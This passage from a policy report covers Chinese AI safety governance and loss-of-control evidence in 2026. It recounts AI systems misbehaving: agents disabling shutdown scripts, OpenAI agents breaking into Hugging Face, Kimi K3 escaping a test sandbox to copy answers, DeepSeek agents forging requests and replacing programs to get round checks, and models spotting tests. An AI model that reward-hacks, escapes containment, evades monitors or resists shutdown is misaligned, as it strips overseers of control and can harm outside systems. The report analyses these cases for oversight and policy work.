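A general AI law is further away. China's legislative plans in 2025 suggested no hurry to pass one, but in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. By mid-October Concordia AI was reporting on draft AI laws written by experts. Such drafts can influence the final text, but they don't show which parts the government will accept. A law could make some of the framework's recommendations binding, or deal mainly with copyright, liability and support for industry.

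Courts have begun to fill part of the gap. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion by the Supreme People's Court on liability for AI. Someone harmed by generative AI that is purely software has to show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take relative to its users. This usefully complements the May guidelines, because a company might otherwise argue that a user who has the final say is also ultimately responsible.

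### What a developer would have to do

Suppose a Chinese company tests a new model and finds that it disables its own shutdown script. The framework would help its engineers recognise this as a known danger, and the May guidelines would have them block the behaviour and recover from it. If the company released the model anyway and it harmed someone, the test results would make it hard for the company to deny fault in court. But a court would act only after the harm, and only if a victim could trace the harm to the model.

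As Reuters and Yablonskaya describe them, neither the duties in the guidelines nor the court's opinion includes an instruction for the company to stop training. The framework is not binding, so it couldn't force the company to stop anyway. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes a call to make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". For now, the company mostly decides when such a moment has come.

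Chinese authorities have power over AI releases, as Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) points out. Companies that offer chatbots to the public already go through security assessments and registration, and officials could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without building a new system. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. OpenAI's agents were being tested internally when they escaped, so a check before release would have come too late to stop them.

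Enforcement has concentrated on other AI rules. It intensified in 2026 because of requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Lu judged in July that China still emphasised the safety of applications and made only modest demands on the underlying models.

Western proposals often rely on capability thresholds, which commit a developer to take certain precautions, or to stop, once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The nearest Chinese equivalent is risk grading, which version 2.0 introduced, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 grades a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, then matches the precautions to the grade. Only the intelligence criterion is about capability. A very capable model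 still in the laboratory has no application and hardly any users, so it could get too low a grade unless assessors give intelligence far more weight than the other two criteria.

China has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies, the first step of Amodei's plan. Under its standards, developers may commission outside safety assessments, and independent bodies and security researchers are expected to test open models. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking anyone, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. They still can't see how the company trained the model or what the company found in its own tests.

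## Huawei's chairman on whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to be dangerous

On 17 September, three days after TC260 warned that AI was accelerating its own development, Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese developers were in a position to notice such dangers. Xu, one of China's best-known technology executives, is Huawei's rotating chairman, a post that several executives take in turn. He was answering reporters at the company's annual conference in Shanghai, who had asked him about the American calls for a slowdown.

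In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), Xu says the main American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are, so they might perceive a type of risk that developers in China cannot. He thinks Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, and adds that China has to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

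Other reports made him sound more certain. The New York Post had him saying that Chinese researchers must go faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*), but all three sentences that Reuters quotes for this argument contain the word "maybe". Huawei published its own record of the session on 5 October. As IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) summarises it, Xu also said that once Chinese developers reach that level, they may come to feel the same way as the leading American ones, which left open the possibility that the Americans were right.

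Huawei has a lot to lose from a slowdown. It is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced AI, and it launched new chip technologies on the day Xu spoke, as ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reported. The Global Times suspected Anthropic of holding views on AI risk that suited its business, and the same suspicion could apply to Xu. But he had little need to seek more orders, since he said that day that Huawei couldn't make enough equipment to meet domestic demand. Huawei also owes much of its position to the export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Amodei's proposal to tighten them might help it at home.

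### Whether danger starts at a certain level

Xu's argument has three premises: the risks appear only above some level of capability, Chinese models are below that level, and developers have to reach it to understand the risks. The first two alone would suggest that Chinese developers are safe as long as their models stay below that level, and only the third gives them a reason to speed up.

The first premise is partly right. OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face in July if they had been poor hackers. But there is probably no single level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. An agent needs very little ability to delete its user's files, much more to break out of a sandbox, and probably far more to take over a large part of the internet. Whether it does any of these things also depends on how its developer trained it.

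Chinese models already had some of the relevant abilities in 2026. Software companies sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out what the fix repairs. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An agent that escaped could use the same skill, though this does not show that GLM 5.3 would attack anyone unprompted. Testers had also found some Chinese models misbehaving.

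### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, citing a study by Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The Asia Society estimated two to three months.

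A more recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December by Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models. He counts the days from the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, was 64. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September.

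By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had come out. The lag is smallest on the day of a release and grows until the next one, so its size depends heavily on when it is measured. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured on that day, the model was 52 days behind.

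Raschka's figures cover open-weight models, but they are a reasonable guide to China because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If a closed Chinese model is nearer the frontier than Kimi, the figures overstate China's lag.

The gap between models can change faster when measured in test scores than in days. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the index may explain part of the difference, since Raschka mentions that its tests change between versions.

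Xu also spoke at a time when Chinese AI looked weak. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a lull of more than two months after Kimi K3, in which Chinese companies released only lighter, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic released one flagship after another. Some people concluded that Chinese developers had relied on distillation and were stuck now that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against it. 佘 regards Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model anyway. That is fair evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation, though it can't show that Moonshot did none.

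Xu's second premise may have been true when he spoke, but it was much harder to defend six weeks later. If no publicly available closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September, then by late October a Chinese company was selling a model that scored higher than any model American companies were selling at the time of the July break-ins.

It could still be true of unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and the July agents were being tested inside OpenAI, so they may have been running on something stronger than any public model. Xu's argument depends on the gap between internal models, because a developer can find that a model is dangerous in its own tests months before customers see it. Nobody has published a good measure of that gap. American companies have more computing power, so they can probably keep a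 larger lead in private than in public.

Pacing could make the public figures even less reliable. If Anthropic holds back new models while Moonshot keeps releasing its own, the measured gap will shrink even if Anthropic's real lead does not.

Xu's remark that only the Americans know how advanced their models are also weakens his own case. If only they know, he can't tell how far behind Chinese models are. He could reply that computing power is a good guide, but a shortage of chips could keep Chinese developers from noticing risks in another way. Asia Society's term "compute scarcity" covers limited access to leading chips for safety evaluation as well as for training. A developer may miss a danger because it lacks the chips to test for it, and speeding up would make this worse if training took chips away from testing.

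### Recursive self-improvement in China

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab partly agrees with Xu. She told The Wall Street Journal that AI is progressing faster in the United States, so people at American companies "may see more dangerous things", Stan reported. But in the essay that Thorbecke drew on, Qian gives two main examples of Chinese progress that different terminology may hide.

In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how agents use tools on real tasks and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned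 recursive self-improvement.

Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. A software company has good reasons to automate its coding whatever it believes about AGI, and the Shanghai laboratory presented its research in terms of the government's targets for AI adoption.

Her examples are better evidence of what Chinese developers are trying to do than of how far they have got. A hundred new designs matter only if some of them work better than existing ones, and MiniMax's figure doesn't show how much its engineers decided and checked. The vocabulary can also mislead in the other direction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that terms such as "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions. It instead classifies the work by what a system improves and how far humans remain involved. That is a better test than whether a company uses the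 American phrase, but companies often leave out the details needed to apply it.

Chinese developers were openly using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by September. On the day Xu spoke, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote that the full version was still far off but that its smallest loop already existed. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that Zhipu's model GLM-5.3-Flash had improved the software that serves it to users, roughly tripling the system's capacity in two weeks. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. An agent powered by GLM-5.3 did most of the work, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026).

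Tang said that the agent usually got stuck because it could not identify why things had got worse, and rarely because it could not write the code. A message that speed has dropped by 20 per cent does not show which part of the system is at fault, and a full test takes hours. His team therefore built quick, narrow checks that the agent could run itself to find out whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under given conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages, and its fix cut the overhead of moving data from over 30 per cent to under 1 per cent.

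This loop is real but limited. Faster software does not make a model more intelligent, and engineers can remove a given inefficiency only once. People at Zhipu still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every risky change. But the gains free up scarce chips, and Tang's team can use the completed tasks to train the next model, which could let improvements start to build on one another. Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before and earmarked 60 per cent of it for recursive self-improvement. It plans to have its models create training data and tasks for their successors, as well as tune the infrastructure.

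Tang is also a counterexample to Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers can't perceive the risks. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was arguing that self-improving AI was a critical path to AGI and would create new risks for human oversight. Not every Chinese developer sounds as concerned. jacquesthibs reported that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may expect self-improvement to level off before it becomes dangerous.

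### Learning from American accidents

Chinese officials have already learned from accidents elsewhere, without anyone in China first having to build a more powerful model. Version 3.0 of the safety framework appears to draw on the July break-ins, and Reuters reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents.

Many of the practical lessons from July are about containment. An engineer in Hangzhou can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet without having a model capable enough to find it. The engineer also doesn't need such a model to monitor agents during a test or to keep the off switch where a model can't reach it.

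Other lessons do require a capable model. Researchers need an agent that pursues its score at other people's expense before they can study why it does so and whether different training would prevent it. Amodei made a similar point about the models of 2023, so he and Xu agree on more than their conclusions suggest. But Chinese researchers no longer have to wait for such models, because they can download Kimi K3.

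How much Chinese developers can learn from American incidents depends on what American companies publish. An airline can learn from another airline's crash if it has a detailed accident report. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI said it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. If these disclosures contain enough technical detail, they would give Chinese developers much of what Xu wanted them to gain by speeding up.

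Xu may still be right about people, since developers probably take a danger more seriously after their own model has misbehaved than after reading about someone else's accident. But waiting for that to happen only works as a plan if the first sign of danger is mild and leaves time to react. Version 3.0 describes models that hide their abilities from testers, which could delay the first sign, and recursive self-improvement could then leave less time to react. Chinese developers would also have to be able to slow down once they felt the risk. The American companies, which according to Xu could already feel it, were finding that very hard.

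## Kimi K3 and other Chinese models tested for loss of control

Six weeks before Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to be dangerous, the American company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a sandbox during a test of its hacking ability. The model was meant to solve the exercises using only what was in the sandbox, but it found an opening in the restrictions, reached the internet and copied the answers. Thorbecke cited the case in October as a sign that escaping containment is not "a distinctly American risk".

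### The sandbox test

News reports often linked the test to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI wrote the sandbox software and gives it away, but Frontier ran the test independently, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). Reuters later wrote that Kimi K3 had bypassed an AISI testing sandbox, which is accurate about who wrote the software but could make readers think that AISI made the discovery. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, says the test took place in the UK, probably because of the same confusion.

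Frontier announced its finding on Thursday 6 August, and AISI objected almost at once. AISI told Bloomberg that its tool had no inherent vulnerability and that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, adds that AISI called Frontier's account inaccurate and irresponsible. Frontier replied that it had used the tool's default settings and had privately sent AISI the details. Neither disputed that a model could use the opening. Both could be right about its cause if the default settings allow some outside access and AISI expects users to close it off.

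How bad the behaviour was depends partly on what Kimi K3 had been told. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, was not surprised by the result, and said that a model given a goal without very clear limits on how to reach it may find its own route. Some of the American cases that summer were worse, because Kimi K3 only downloaded answers that were already public and did not break into anything. Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations, even though they had been told that they had no internet access. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service to get online.

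Researchers call this reward hacking: getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also seem to have been pursuing a score, so the two cases have a similar cause, though one was far more serious. Frontier warned that other models with the same access could probably find the same shortcut, The Standard reported in *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. If so, the test is evidence about capable agents in general, and little of it is specific to Chinese ones.

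Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg and later declined to discuss the test with 每日经济新闻. But its technical report on Kimi K3, published on 27 July, had already described the problem. Moonshot wrote that agents explore their surroundings more aggressively as they become more capable and their tasks get harder, and that they may try reward hacking. In early experiments, agents had crashed the core of the operating system several times through unexpected actions. Moonshot did not want to restrict their exploration, so it moved them into more strongly isolated virtual machines.

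### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks earlier by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports only his claim about guardrails. The assessment is based on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

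| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 outperformed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, but was well behind the leading American models. The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because the two agencies tested them with their safeguards off, while ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards were on during testing but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal in July might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refused.

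Kimi K3's single complete attack in 10 attempts is still significant. The two agencies saw it before Wang Tiezhen, a former Hugging Face executive, told 每日经济新闻 that open models could help defenders analyse attacks but could not yet carry out a whole attack themselves. However, the test conditions were easy, because the network had no active defenders, setting off alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

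The agencies had also told Kimi K3 to attack, so their results show what it could do when told to, not what it would do unprompted. In Frontier's test it broke the spirit of the rules without being asked, but this took hardly any hacking skill. Neither test found Kimi K3 doing what the July agents did, which was to attack outsiders skilfully without being asked.

### Misbehaviour in DeepSeek's training

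Thorbecke's other example was a DeepSeek paper, which she said "bluntly warns" that agent behaviour can be untrustworthy. The paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), describes the sandbox system DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, is the last of more than 100 authors.

The phrase "Agent execution is untrustworthy" is milder in context. It is one of seven facts about agents that shaped the system's design; others are that agents run for a long time and that their work may be interrupted. It means the system cannot rely on an agent to leave files and machines intact. An engineer would say much the same about any program from an unknown source.

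In a later, more worrying passage that Thorbecke does not mention, Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's own files and communication channels for any answers left there. Some tried to forge requests from users, and some tried to replace a system program to get around checks. DeepSeek's engineers then restricted access to the files and channels. One agent tried another way around the new restrictions, which damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

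Other failures were accidents. One agent searched so widely through its machine that it triggered a bug that crashed the machine. Another was supposed to attack a separate target in a hacking exercise but ran the attack on itself.

This is better evidence than the Kimi K3 test because the agents were doing ordinary training and evaluation tasks, not a test set up to see whether a model would misbehave. DeepSeek's agent also looked for a way round a barrier put there to stop it, whereas Kimi K3 used an opening that someone had left. An agent that treats its developer's restrictions as obstacles to get round would be hard to control if it were much more capable. The behaviour also makes it harder to believe Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers may not yet be able to perceive the risks.

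The paper gives examples without rates, so it is much harder to say how common the behaviour is. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. A few dozen incidents at that scale would be very rare, while thousands a day would suggest a regular pattern. For comparison, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, according to *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is about one in 47,000, though it covers only the most serious kind of incident.

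The agents in DeepSeek's examples were trying to get answers, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were trying to escape or resist being switched off. The engineers noticed this and tightened the rules, but they write that their access controls solve only part of the problem. Their experiments measure the system's speed and memory use, so the paper does not show how well the controls work.

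DeepSeek also uses agents to build many of the environments in which it trains other agents, because people could not build enough of them by hand. This is a small part of recursive self-improvement, though humans still set the rules and a separate platform checks the results. The builders and the agents in training have separate accounts, and DeepSeek deletes leftover data so that no answers remain in the finished environment. Otherwise, an agent that found answers and scored well by using them would be trained to look for more.

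### Tests for the ingredients of loss of control

In her December column, Thorbecke mentioned research aimed more directly at loss of control. A safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the "basic building blocks" of losing human control were already appearing and could be measured. She did not name the models or say how often the behaviours occurred. Her summary therefore supports only the conclusion that some of the necessary behaviours exist in models that anyone can download.

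For people to lose control of an AI system, it would have to pursue something they did not want, be able to act on it, and get past whatever was meant to stop it. Any one of these can be harmless by itself. For example, a model that deceives its testers but can do little else is a nuisance, while one that is very good at hacking but always stops when told to is dangerous mainly if the wrong person uses it.

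*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to measure whether 13 frontier models have objectives that diverge from what people want, whether they can act on those objectives, and whether the controls on them are weak. To check the resulting scores, the researchers compared them with how often models failed in 400 test cases. The cases covered four dangers, including covert scheming and several AI systems working together to undermine their overseers.

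Models with higher scores tended to fail more often. The correlation was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the score helps predict failures but leaves a lot unexplained. The failures all happened in tests, and a method that predicts those may not predict what happens in an office or a power station. Still, the study found that risk did not depend on capability alone and models differed in how well they evaded monitoring. This is further evidence against Xu's premise that danger starts at a certain level of ability.

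Chinese researchers were running such tests well before the September warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, updated the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of five areas of risk, including hacking, deception and models that copy themselves.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, considers how much this kind of research can establish. It judges loss of control to be "weakly plausible" on current evidence, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. Many of the warning signs come from artificial situations and might not appear in real use. The review finds that the theoretical arguments still stand, because the dangerous behaviour might emerge only in models more capable than any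 tested so far.

The judgement seems about right for the Chinese models too. The complaint about artificial settings applies less to DeepSeek's incidents, but they are examples from one company, and none of them went beyond its own computers and publicly available code.

Artificial tests have become harder to trust because models increasingly recognise them as tests. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never showing this awareness to nearly matching American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote while working through a problem that the scenario was probably fictional.

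方寸跃迁 (Fangcun Yueqian), a Chinese company that tests models for safety, ran into the same difficulty in October. It found that a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had improved markedly on several safety measures. But in tests with an obvious conflict over safety, the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 77 to 95 per cent of cases, 新智元 reported. When the testers disguised the task as ordinary engineering or research, the figure fell to between 25 and 67 per cent. American models do this too. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced such suspicions in 41.1 per cent of samples, up from 27.7 per cent for the previous generation.

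A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one, so some of DeepSeek's apparent improvement could be unreal. A model may also be careless with real systems because it mistakes them for part of a test. Anthropic said that when Claude reached real systems, it took everything it first encountered to be part of the simulation.

### What Chinese developers publish

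Outsiders know fairly little about what most Chinese developers find in their own tests. Five of 10 leading developers reported safety results with at least one release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cited in September. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted individual models instead. It examined 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

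The two figures are so far apart mainly because Concordia AI counts developers and SemiAnalysis counts models. If a developer publishes results for one model and nothing for 20 others, Concordia AI counts it as a success, while SemiAnalysis records 20 failures. Concordia AI's figure therefore makes the industry look better than it is. SemiAnalysis's probably makes it look worse, because it covers years when AI was much weaker and includes small models as well as flagships. Neither figure includes tests that a company ran but did not disclose.

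SemiAnalysis found that only nine of the 857 models, or 1.1 per cent, had safety results at or before launch. Thorbecke wrote that 3.6 per cent of releases were "accompanied by" a safety report, but for most of those 31 models the results came after launch. Late results are still useful to customers and researchers, but they can't help anyone outside the company to object before it publishes a model's weights.

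The changes that Thorbecke listed in December are too recent to appear in these figures, and they differ a good deal in value.

Tencent's system card for Hy4 is the clearest advance in openness. At 81 pages, it is somewhat shorter than the cards for closed American models, which run to over 100 pages. But it includes outside evaluations, which matter more than length because readers don't have to rely on Tencent's word for everything. One such card would barely change SemiAnalysis's percentage, but it would matter much more if other Chinese companies did the same for their strongest models.

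DeepSeek's outside assessment of V4 Pro addresses the most relevant question, whether the system could escape human control. But it seems to have come late, because people outside the company were already testing V4 Pro in June. An assessment that late can improve the next model but can't affect the decision to release this one. DeepSeek also commissioned the assessment, so it may have had some say in the terms. The American evaluator METR avoids this problem by taking its money from foundations and individuals (about $71 million in six months, according to 新智元) rather than from the companies whose models it evaluates.

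Zhipu did better on timing, since it reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before it released the weights in stages. It had some reason to be careful, because an outside evaluation had found its previous model, GLM-5.2, only a few months behind the leading American models on capability but far behind on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A staged release lets a company stop if something goes wrong early on, which it can't do once the full weights are public.

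ByteDance, which owns TikTok, announced a new department for alignment and preparedness on 14 October and began recruiting for it worldwide. The department may become important, but at that stage it consisted mostly of job advertisements.

Moonshot acted most directly on a model's abilities by making Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking, a real sacrifice for the sake of safety.

AISI's later results suggest that considerable ability remains. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) summarises a comparison in which the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two. Neither finished the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

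Making a model worse at hacking also does little about the behaviour Frontier reported. Kimi K3 got out through an existing opening, which a much worse hacker could have used. To prevent that, Moonshot would have to train its models to respect the purpose of a restriction, or at least to tell someone when they find a gap in it.

### Open weights

Kimi K3's release shows how little time there can be to act on a warning. Moonshot began offering the model on its own servers on 16 July. A week later, AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July, as planned, and Frontier announced its finding 10 days later. By then, Moonshot could change the version on its own servers but not the copies already downloaded.

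Moonshot and DeepSeek responded to misbehaviour largely by building strongly isolated machines for their agents. This is sensible inside their own data centres, but the machines don't come with the weights. Anyone who downloads a model has to recreate the isolation, and many users won't have the skill or money to do it.

Downloaders can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and removed the safeguards from all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Models learn to refuse requests through training, and further training can undo this. Leaving dangerous material out of the training should hold up better, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it is missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus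 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better ways of making models forget dangerous abilities. It treats addressing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest, since the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release.

Most of this is about people misusing a model, but open weights also remove one obstacle to loss of control. A closed model that tried to copy itself elsewhere would first have to steal its weights from a company that guards them closely, whereas an agent running on Kimi K3 could download K3's weights like anyone else. It would still need a lot of expensive computing power to run them, and someone might notice the charges.

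Open weights also have substantial benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. AISI and CAISI had to limit their tests of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, but other researchers no longer faced that restriction once they could run the model themselves. In one sense, a developer that publishes its weights but no safety results is more open than a company that issues a long system card and withholds the weights.

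Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford the largest American companies' fees. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate excludes startups that use only closed models, so it doesn't show that most startups rely on Chinese AI.

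The July break-in is the best example of the benefits. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse how OpenAI's agents had got into its systems, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reported. Investigating an attack involves many of the same questions as planning one, and a cautious model may refuse to answer them. According to AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open-weight hacking model available in June. Anyone else who downloaded it could use the same skills that helped the investigators.

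## President Trump and the American critics of the slowdown call

Amodei's plan depended heavily on Washington, because only the US government could exempt the companies from antitrust rules, require every American frontier developer to accept outside evaluators, or tighten the controls on chips. Two days after his essay, President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. Other Americans objected for different reasons, and one of them wanted the government to be much tougher on AI companies.

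### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress began responding to the researchers before Amodei published anything. By 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, lawmakers who rarely joined debates about AI were calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from company staff. Democrats led it, and a smaller number of Republicans joined.

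Dozens of members wanted urgent action, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little agreement on what to do:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that a person could use to stop an AI system.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
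- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

Since some models have disabled their own shutdown scripts, a kill switch would only be reliable if the model couldn't reach it.

Some legislation was already under way. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were writing a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks". Klobuchar wanted companies to test their models with government experts. In July, six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits for the developers of the most powerful models. On 9 September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

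The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote in that time on a narrow bill about data centres, and many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats demanded restrictions again in late November. They were reacting to news that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. But 11 weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new federal laws, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

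### Trump's statements

Trump first dismissed the warnings on Thursday 10 September, before Amodei's essay. He told reporters at Dallas Fort Worth airport that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story published by Tuoi Tre News, reported that he was worried the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win.

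He went further on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay, while watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg. When a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press story *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but did not suggest any. (A Reuters report in The Straits Times has "very negative forces" and dates the remarks to 14 September, but the Associated Press had published them by Sunday afternoon in Washington.)

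On Monday he was much less accommodating. He posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). News reports generally took the "conspiracy" to mean any effort to constrain AI. But the mention of data centres matters, because many communities were trying to block them over farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump was grouping these residents with AI researchers who feared extinction, though the two groups had little in common.

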